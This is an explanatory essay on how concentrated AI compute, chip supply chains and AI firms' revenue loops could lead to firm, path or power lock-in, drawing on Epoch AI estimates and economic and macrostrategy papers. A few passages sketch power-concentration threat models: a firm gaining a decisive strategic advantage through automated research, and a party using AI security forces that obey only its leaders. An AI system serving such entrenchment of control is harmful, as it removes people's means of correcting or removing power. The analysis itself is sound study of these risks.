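# Compute concentration and whether leading AI firms can lock in the path of AI

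## The claim and the terms it uses

Compute is the computing capacity that firms and researchers use to develop, train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it belongs to a few very large data centre owners called hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. The AI models at or near the best current capability also come from a few companies, called frontier developers. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier developer.

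Economists who study the AI industry have mostly asked whether prices rise and new firms stay out, as they would for any concentrated market. Writers on the long-term future fear that an early leader could make its position permanent, decide which kind of AI gets built, and gain political power that nobody can take back.

### The chain of argument

The larger worry rests on several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The first is that a few firms own most of the compute. The second is that a lead in compute pays for itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, gives the usual version of this argument, in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers and developers, and their money buys the next generation of infrastructure.

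Customers then come to depend on one supplier. They write software for its systems and train their staff on them, until the switching cost (what a customer must spend or lose to move to another supplier) exceeds anything a rival can offer. As more of the industry builds around the leader's products, the leader's technical approach becomes the standard, even for its competitors. Automated research is supposed to widen the gap further, because once AI systems can improve AI, the firm with the most compute can run the most of them. At the extreme, that firm would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals if it chose to.

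In the last step of the chain, economic control becomes lasting political control. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, traces the idea that dependence converts into power to Albert Hirschman's 1945 work on trade, in which a large state steers commerce toward smaller partners and then exploits their dependence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes a milder version in which people hand more and more decisions to tools owned by two companies, and the companies gain influence without seizing it.

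### Three kinds of lock-in

Firm lock-in means that the leading firm keeps its lead because rivals cannot profitably catch up. Suppose a challenger would have to spend $5 billion to match the leader's model, and the leader could halve its prices as soon as the challenger launched. Investors who foresaw the price cut would not fund the challenger. The leader could keep its lead even if it replaced its entire technology twice in the meantime.

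Path lock-in occurs when one technical approach persists because switching is too costly, even if another would be better. For example, chip designers and programmers might spend ten years fitting their tools to one type of model before somebody finds a design that would be cheaper and safer after ten years of the same attention. The new design runs slowly on existing chips, so nobody funds that work. Even twenty evenly matched competitors could all get stuck building the same thing this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such outcomes often have less to do with technical superiority than with coordination, sunk costs, organisational routine and small accidents. The broader term is path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences.

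Power lock-in means that a small group holds political or economic control that others cannot remove. For example, a ruling party might staff the police and the army with AI systems that take orders only from its leaders, so that the voters and soldiers who once had the means to do so could no longer remove it from power. The party would not need to own an AI company, and it could change suppliers every five years.

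| Conclusion | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Firm lock-in | At least one lasting barrier: a compute lead that pays for itself, dependent customers, or automated research that widens the lead | A single technical standard; political control |
| Path lock-in | A technical approach that has become the standard and costs too much to replace | A dominant firm; automated research; political control |
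| Power lock-in | Control that others cannot resist or do without, its conversion into political control, and the failure of every means of removal | A single technical standard; a long commercial lead, if a short one is large enough |

The number of links affects how probable the full story is. If six independent claims each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 12 per cent. The six claims here are not independent, since a firm that can finance its own lead is also better placed to automate research, so the real figure would be higher. Still, good evidence for the early links adds little support for the last one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who claims it does must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means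 of correction fail.

### The layers of AI supply

A company can dominate one stage of AI production and have no presence at the next. The supply chain begins with the machines that make chips. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a guide for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, named the Dutch firm ASML as the only maker of the photolithography equipment needed for the most advanced chips. Chip factories buy these machines, and a new factory cost more than $20 billion by 2023. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC took roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the revenue from leading-edge production. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories and send their designs to TSMC.

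Cloud companies put the chips into data centres and rent out the capacity. Vipra and Myers West estimated that only about 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could host the large clusters on which developers train AI. Model developers either rent this capacity or own it. Applications come last. One example is a retailer's customer-service chatbot that runs on a model another company trained.

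*Artificial Intelligence* compares all the layers on one index and finds that concentration rises upstream, towards the chips and the machines that make them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also finds that compute and hardware are the most concentrated layer, followed by models. It uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all players' shares, which equals 1 for a monopoly. Compute and hardware score 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal players, which would count as unconcentrated in an ordinary market. But the index here measures business ties between companies without weighting them by sales or chips, so it is poor evidence about who controls the capacity.

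Powerful firms in different layers sometimes limit each other's power. In 2023 Nvidia gave small cloud companies such as CoreWeave preferential access to its scarce H100 chips, partly to stop the big cloud providers from moving into chip design, according to Vipra and Myers West. A monopolist may want many customers in the layer it supplies. Vertical integration, in which one firm operates in several layers, removes that check. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains frontier models and sells applications built on them, so a model developer that rents Google's computers is paying a competitor.

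### Training a model and running it

Developers use compute to train a model and then to run it each time someone uses it, which is called inference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training, the first stage of training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers pass an enormous collection of text, images and other data through the model, adjusting the strength of its internal connections as it makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less compute and much more human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs at the frontier have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

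The economic case for concentration is based on the difference between training a model and running it. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, observed that training is a large fixed cost, while each additional use of the finished model costs very little. If a model costs $500 million to train, the training cost is $5 per user with 100 million users and $500 per user with one million. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several.

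That reasoning was more straightforward in 2023 than it is now. Developers have since made large gains with reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and so use more compute on each question. When more of a firm's costs recur with each use, it gains less from spreading the cost of training over more users. But these recurring costs favor firms that own their chips over firms that rent them. Inference also matters to the claim about automated research, because the compute available for running models limits how many automated researchers a firm can run at once.

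### Why the long-term future comes into it

Macrostrategy is the study of how present choices affect the long-term future of civilisation. People who work on it would not normally care about market shares. If one company dominates AI for ten years, its customers overpay and some better products never appear, and then a rival or a court ends its dominance. The economic harm may be very large, but a society can recover from it. An arrangement that outlasts its makers is different because people born long afterwards live under it and cannot undo it.

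In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill responds to the standard objection that nothing lasts, so the effects of present choices fade. He says that past change had particular causes. Rulers died, could not fix the values of the next generation, and faced competition from outsiders. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any cognitive task a human can, might remove those causes, since software does not age and its owners can copy it exactly.

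MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. This is looser than the everyday sense. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a paper on AI's environmental risks, uses the term only when a past choice makes the alternatives effectively inaccessible. MacAskill thinks such a test misses a central case, in which a ruler could change course at any time but never does.

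MacAskill also describes how short-lived control might become permanent, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. A government secures itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those 20 to secure another 40. If it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each term, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten terms. Ten doubling terms add up to more than 10,000 years, whereas ten terms of 10 years each add up to a century. For control to last indefinitely, the risk of failure must also shrink from term to term. MacAskill gives reasons to expect this (better prediction, an end to disruptive inventions) but no measurements. A dominant AI company matters to macrostrategy if its commercial lead could serve as the first of those terms.

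### How the concern developed

The two lines of thought developed separately. MacAskill set out the worry about values in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. The economist Robin Hanson agreed with much of the book, but complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill was using "value lock-in" to refer to different things.

The argument about compute took shape in September 2023, when Vipra and Myers West wrote that computing infrastructure affects who can build AI, what kind gets built and who profits, and that it adds to the political power of firms that already dominate the industry. They outlined all three kinds of lock-in, though much of their evidence concerned a chip shortage at the time. Vipra and Korinek published their analysis of natural monopoly in the same month. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier and worried mainly that a leader at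 the frontier would extend its hold to the businesses that build on its models.

Within fourteen months the market had changed enough for the same two economists to rewrite their paper. In 2023 they had described one model, OpenAI's GPT-4, as having a clear lead. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and that some of them released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The economists now called competition fierce, but they still warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market in the long run. If AGI arrived, they argued, that market would be the whole economy, and dominance in it would probably bring an unprecedented accumulation of power.

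Official assessments put more weight on the barriers to entry. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which an international panel of experts prepared for governments, warned that AI could centralise decisions in a few companies to an unprecedented degree. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that the market remained highly concentrated. This is compatible with what Korinek and Vipra saw, since a few firms can dominate a market and still compete with each other. The OECD reports that rivals have repeatedly contested the lead in model capabilities and that prices have fallen, but it expects the structural risks to competition to intensify.

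The February 2026 edition of the safety report has no chapter on market concentration. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of capability, so the omission is not evidence that the problem has eased. They report that the cost of a leading model keeps rising, but also that numerous projects now rely less on large central facilities because of distillation, the training of a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs, and methods for spreading training across many sites. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it helps followers more than it helps anyone trying to take the lead.

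A small field now studies lock-in itself. The research organisation Forethought published MacAskill's essay in August 2025. Formation Research, a nonprofit start-up, works only on the risk of lock-in and treats oligopoly among AI companies as one of several routes to it. MacAskill's most vivid case starts roughly where the economists' analysis ends. He supposes that a global hegemon, which could be a country or a company, already exists, and asks how long it could last.

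## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI development. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of these came from tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent of the world total, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

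OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest frontier developers, barely appear in these figures because they rent nearly all their compute.

### How Epoch AI counts chips

There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from the revenue that chip sellers report. It uses analysts' price estimates to convert that revenue into numbers of chips, then divides the chips among buyers. To add up different chips, it converts them into H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, and it works better for training than for inference.

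Nvidia's chips are the hardest to trace to their owners, because Nvidia has many customers and rarely says what each one buys. It has told investors that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the buyers using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia, then compares the result with what the buyers spent on buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta provided about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget during an AI building boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13 per cent. Its other estimates for 2025 are about 21 per cent for Microsoft, 9 per cent each for Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 per cent for Oracle.

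Epoch AI counts all chips designed by Google or Amazon as owned by their designer. This helps explain how the five can own 71 per cent of all compute while buying only a little over half of Nvidia's output.

Some of Epoch AI's revisions have been large. In March 2026 it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own numbers. In April it found it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, inflating the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the five companies' share had risen from about 60 per cent to about two-thirds. Removing a double count of that size would by itself raise the two-thirds figure to about 70 per cent. The earlier and revised estimates both show the share rising by seven or eight points over two years, so that increase is more certain than the exact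 share.

The ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the rise may have slowed since then. Nvidia said that customers outside the five had led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone. Its *AI chips* page puts 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. China's share is nearly twice its share in the ownership data, but the customs estimate counts the chips that ended up in a country, whoever owns them. The original 5 per cent also left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data at the end of April. Neither figure covers the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

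### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published its first full estimates of the compute the largest developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The estimates cover five American developers in December 2025, including SpaceXAI, the former xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
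|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own data centres |

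The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's chip count from that figure by assuming that the capacity added each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales. As a check, it also makes an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

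The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip.

Estimating Google DeepMind's compute requires separating the laboratory's use from the rest of Google's. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that 69 per cent of them were installed and running. Google's finance chief had said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served the cloud business. Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind's models took up 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half. That comes to about 46 per cent of the 3.42 million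 running, or 1.58 million. The two DeepMind percentages are partly guesswork, which is why the interval is so wide. For Meta, Epoch AI made what it calls a "pretty rough" assumption that the AI laboratory got about half of the company's chips and the systems that choose advertisements and posts got the rest.

OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind may therefore not be real. The comparison also depends on how Epoch AI counts compute. It counts the compute that cloud companies use to sell Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves out the chips on which Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for them. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. A year earlier, DeepMind's median estimate was slightly higher, at 420,000 H100-equivalents to OpenAI's 384,000, but those intervals also overlap.

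Because so much of this compute is rented, it can move quickly from one company to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone had about half as much compute as SpaceXAI had been using in total a few months before. Epoch AI describes the deal in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which also compares the five developers with the rest of the world.

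By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, but new chips take weeks or months to install. Assuming a three-month delay, about 16 million were running. Epoch AI concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of those. Its median estimates for the five, published in September, add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of 16 million. If the delay was six months, only about 12 million were running, and the developers' share rises to 51 per cent.

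Epoch AI does not have a full breakdown of the remaining compute. Some of it probably goes to smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, recommendation systems for social media and advertising, and AI for images, biology and robotics. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry as a whole, so their share may rise.

### What a concentration index makes of these numbers

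Competition authorities usually calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index from percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 rather than 1. Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The threshold in the previous guidelines, from 2010, was 2,500.

If the five developers are the whole market, their shares are 28.4, 25.8, 19.4, 16.3 and 10.0 per cent, and the squares of those shares add up to about 2,220. That is highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines but only moderately concentrated under the older ones. Counting only five firms guarantees a score above the 2023 threshold, whatever their shares, because the lowest possible score for five firms is 2,000, reached when all five are the same size.

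If the market is instead all the AI compute running in the world, about 16 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI's share falls to 10.9 per cent and SpaceXAI's to 3.8 per cent, and the five together contribute only about 325 points. Other users would add at most about 240 if none were larger than SpaceXAI, and the market would still count as unconcentrated. If the total were 12 million, the five would contribute about 580.

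The two results differ nearly sevenfold, although the five firms have the same chips in both. Under the guidelines, the choice between such markets usually depends on what buyers could switch to if prices rose. A developer that wants to rent chips can outbid a company that uses them for advertising, and the Colossus deal shows that even a direct competitor will give up its chips for enough money. The wide market is therefore the better measure for access to compute, at least once existing contracts expire. The narrow market is better for access to the best available models, because a customer who needs one can't substitute a recommendation system. Even then, the narrow market leaves out the Chinese laboratories, and shares of compute are a poor proxy for shares of sales. Meta, for example, used almost a million H100-equivalents while still trying to catch up with the leading models.

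The concentration of ownership falls between these results. Google's quarter of the world's compute contributes about 625 points. The other four hyperscalers together hold about 46 per cent, which adds about 530 points if their shares are equal and at most about 1,070 if none is larger than Google's. The total is between roughly 1,150 and 1,700, plus a little for smaller owners. By this measure, ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, but probably not highly concentrated.

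Regulators use these thresholds from the guidelines to decide which mergers deserve a challenge, and a high score is not illegal in itself. The index also treats firms as independent, so it doesn't reflect that Google both rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it.

### The narrowest points upstream

Far fewer firms compete further up the supply chain. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light of a very short wavelength. ASML has close to 100 per cent of the market for EUV machines, according to News Anyway's *The New Monopoly Question, Who Owns Compute?* (2026). That is a weak source, but its figure is consistent with what Vipra and Myers West reported in 2023.

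TSMC makes 90 per cent of the world's most sophisticated processors, according to The News International's *Global semiconductor market set to pass $1tn in 2026*. Its share of the broader contract-manufacturing market, worth $320 billion, is only 38 per cent, according to the Korean data journalist Ahn Hye-min in *젠슨 황 "중국 시장 화웨이에 넘겨줬다"…한국-대만-중국 반도체 삼국지*. That broader market includes a lot of work unrelated to AI, and a chip designer that needs the newest process can't use most of its capacity.

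AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the last quarter of 2025, SK hynix had 57 per cent of the revenue, Samsung 22 per cent and Micron 21 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Ahn cites. Samsung led this business until about 2020, but then cut back its memory team because it expected little growth.

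Nvidia is well ahead in AI chip design but has real competitors. By the end of 2025 it had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents, about 65 per cent of the 20 million total. Google's TPUs made up about 19 per cent and Amazon's Trainium2 about 5 per cent. AMD and Huawei account for most of the rest. AMD sells mainly to Meta and Microsoft. Huawei sells almost entirely within China, where it has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated performance. News Anyway puts Nvidia's share at 88 to 95 per cent, but only of graphics processors for AI, which excludes Google's and Amazon's chips. That figure may be more relevant to a company that wants to buy its own chips, because Google and Amazon had mostly kept theirs for their own use and their cloud customers.

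| Market | Largest shares | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, near 100% | About 10,000 |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | TSMC, 90% | At least 8,100 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia about 65%, Google 19%, Amazon 5% | About 4,600 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 57%, Samsung 22%, Micron 21% | About 4,200 |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google about 25%, next four 46% together | About 1,150–1,700 |

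The memory rows are based on revenue from a single quarter, while the chip design and ownership rows are based on all the compute sold over several years.

It is unclear whether Nvidia's share is falling. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, while new compute from all makers grew about 2.7-fold, so it roughly kept its share of new compute. Over the same year, Google's stock of TPUs grew fourfold while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. Google's share seems to have risen further in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. By comparison, new capacity from all makers takes about nine months to double. However, one quarter is too short to establish a trend, and part of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful chip.

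Nvidia's share looks larger when chips are compared by how well they run AI agents, which work through long tasks and have to keep a lot of text in memory. Li made this comparison in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the results, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 73 per cent of capacity measured this way in mid-2026, but only 50 per cent of peak computing power. Google's TPU v7 supplied about 14 per cent. These numbers come from a model of the hardware. When Epoch AI tested one of the Blackwell chips on a real AI model, the chip handled about half as much work as predicted.

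### Who could ration whom

A supplier can ration its customers if they need more than it can make and can't buy elsewhere. ASML is in that position with TSMC and the other makers of advanced chips. ASML does not yet seem to be the tightest limit on AI, but Dylan Patel, who runs the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, expects it to be by 2030 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*).

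TSMC already has to choose among its customers. Ahn reports that its newest process is sold out until the end of 2026, even though TSMC raised the price of a finished silicon wafer from $20,000 to $30,000. The worst shortage is in packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, where one faulty part can ruin the whole package. According to Patel, Nvidia reserved TSMC's capacity early and Google is now short of it. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but it relies on TSMC to make its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI cites an analyst's claim that Google could not get enough TPUs and had to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, its main rival in chip design.

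The memory makers have similar power for now, because customers have reserved most of their capacity through 2026. Nvidia accounted for about 61 per cent of demand for high-bandwidth memory in 2025, which gives it bargaining power with the three suppliers and leaves less memory for anyone who wants to build a competing chip.

Nvidia in turn can ration chips to the cloud companies, as it did in 2023 when it favoured CoreWeave. Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are the most exposed, because none of them makes its own AI chips on anything like Google's scale. Amazon is less exposed than those three but more exposed than Google.

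Cloud companies can ration computing power to the developers that rent from them. OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced this risk by signing up more suppliers, and Anthropic uses a mix of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Still, Google and Amazon develop their own models, so they have a motive to favour themselves that ASML and TSMC lack.

None of the five developers controls everything it needs. Google comes closest, but it still depends on ASML's machines, TSMC's factories and memory chips from other companies.

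## How a lead in compute can pay for itself

A lead in compute pays for itself if the extra compute earns enough money to buy the next, larger round of compute. In the usual account, a developer with more compute trains a better model, customers and investors pay for it, and the developer spends their money on more compute. For this loop to produce firm lock-in, the leader's advantage has to grow each time. A leader whose advantage stays the same can make large profits for years and still be overtaken.

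### From compute to a better model

Scaling laws are observed regularities that predict how much a model will improve as its developer adds training compute. Korinek and Vipra point out that these laws make investment less uncertain, because a firm can estimate the result before it spends the money. Leading laboratories increased the compute used to train their frontier models about 4.1-fold a year over the 15 years to 2024.

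The same laws limit the advantage a lead gives. Each time a developer wants to improve its model by the same proportion, it has to multiply its compute again. If every tenfold increase in compute cut a model's errors by 20 per cent, a developer with twice its rival's compute would have a model that made only about 6.5 per cent fewer errors. That difference might determine whether an AI agent can finish a long job unsupervised, but someone who wants an email rewritten would not notice it.

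In November 2024 the best models were very close in quality. On a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers, OpenAI's top model had a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the one in fourth place. The third-ranked model came from xAI, which released it only 17 months after Elon Musk founded the company. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could compete at the frontier. xAI's rise supports this step of the loop, since money and compute did produce a good model, but it also means that a rich newcomer can join late.

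A developer also has to divide its compute between training and customers. Anthropic says demand for its Claude models has consistently exceeded its available compute. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic had served everybody who wanted Claude, it would have had less compute to build the next version.

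### From a better model to revenue

The best evidence for this step is Anthropic's growth. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period its compute costs fell as a share of revenue, from 201 per cent to 55 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Better models were probably not the only cause of the revenue growth, since Anthropic's spending on sales and marketing, including fees to companies that resell Claude, grew about sixteenfold.

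Price competition could break the loop. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of serving one more customer. That would leave nothing to pay for development, however good the models were. *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*, a July 2026 essay in Persuasion, describes discounts of up to 75 per cent and claims that developers lose money on virtually all their users.

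Anthropic's accounts do not fit that claim. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying the cost of serving its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. But it earned this margin during a shortage of capacity, and a seller that can't meet existing demand gains little from cutting prices. The margin may shrink as capacity grows.

Customers can also decide they don't need the best model. In a September 2026 survey of 200 companies, open-weight models accounted for more than a third of business use, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). The survey measured use by the amount of text processed, so it overstates the share of spending that went to these cheap models. Microsoft and Meta, both large customers of Anthropic, have cut their internal use of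 Claude in favour of their own systems. Anthropic's revenue still rose by about 45 per cent, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, but it had grown by about 140 per cent the quarter before.

### From revenue to more compute

Larger developers have economies of scale, because pre-training is a large fixed cost and each extra user costs relatively little. Korinek and Vipra also count fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, as a smaller fixed cost. Developers also have economies of scope, meaning one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can check code and plan a holiday, so a developer that enters a second business need not pay for pre-training again.

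In an invented example, two firms each spend $20 billion a year on development and 40 per cent of their revenue on serving users. The larger firm has revenue of $100 billion, so it spends $40 billion on serving users and has $40 billion left after development. The smaller firm has revenue of $25 billion, so it spends $10 billion on serving users and loses $5 billion, even if its model is just as good. It would need revenue of about $33 billion to break even. If the larger firm puts its whole surplus into development, it can spend $60 billion the next year, while the smaller firm has to raise outside money just to spend $20 billion again.

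The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 billion surplus | $5 billion loss |
| Both firms halve their prices and usage stays the same | $10 billion loss | $17.5 billion loss |
| Serving users costs 70% of revenue | $10 billion surplus | $12.5 billion loss |
| The smaller firm can develop its model for $5 billion | $40 billion surplus | $10 billion surplus |

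Halving prices costs the larger firm $50 billion and the smaller one only $12.5 billion. A leader that wants to drive out a challenger this way needs either large reserves or a lot of extra business from the lower prices. The last row weakens the loop most, because a follower that can copy cheaply does not need as much revenue as the leader.

The leading firms' real finances are weaker than those in the example. Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, close to the 60 cents that the invented firms keep after serving their users. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that it still made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, despite earning its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, between April and June. OpenAI, one of the largest users of compute, had revenue of $13.07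 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to press reports of its audited accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Up to the end of 2025, then, investors were paying for much of the growth in compute because they expected revenue later.

To extend its lead, Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much its customers will want, and it could go bankrupt if revenue arrives late. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year. It can't cancel most of these deals unless the supplier defaults.

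### Data and talent

Some versions of the argument add a loop for user data, in which more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Korinek and Vipra accept that this happens but say user data is not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. For example, the leader may learn almost nothing from its ten-millionth conversation about tax returns, while a newcomer learns a great deal from its first hundred thousand.

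Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which AI models generate, so they can substitute compute for data. Google and Meta can also train on material from their own platforms, such as YouTube and Instagram. This gives them an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google and Meta had these platforms before they sold any AI models, so the advantage is not evidence of a feedback loop.

The talent loop is more plausible. Researchers want to work where they have enough compute to build frontier models, and employers use compute to recruit them. Researchers at the best laboratories also learn from each other, so a new firm has to pay extra to hire them away. The researchers a firm hires may then find ways to train models with less compute. Korinek and Vipra support this mostly with economic reasoning and do not measure how much an additional chip helps a firm recruit.

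AI companies also lose expertise when staff leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and took years of experience with them. Meta offered recruits enormous pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", but in May 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up. If a company's AI systems sped up its own research, departing staff would not take that advantage with them in the same way.

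### Whether the market will tip

A market tips when one firm's advantage grows until the firm has nearly all the customers. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. In those markets, a first mover attracted many competitors, most of which lost money for years, until a shake-out left one or a few survivors with monopoly profits. The losses made sense to investors because each firm hoped to be a survivor.

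Four forces helped a few platforms dominate their markets: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback loops from user data, and users' reluctance to switch. Economies of scale are at least as strong in AI. Network effects, in which a product becomes more useful as other people join, are much weaker. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when somebody else signs up.

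The number of firms that can survive depends on whether development costs or the market grows faster. Suppose every firm has the costs in the invented example. A market worth $125 billion leaves $75 billion after serving costs, enough for three developers that spend $20 billion each. If development costs triple while the market only doubles, there is room for two. If costs triple and the market quadruples, there is room for five. Korinek and Vipra said in 2024 that they could not tell which would grow faster, a more cautious view than their 2023 claim of a strong tendency towards natural monopoly. They did think rising costs had helped to push three start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai, into deals with larger companies.

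Anthropic's accounts suggest that revenue has recently grown faster than compute costs. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its compute costs nearly quadrupled, while its revenue grew fourteenfold. But Anthropic is only one successful firm, and some of its new revenue may have been taken from competitors.

### From 20 per cent of the world's compute to 80

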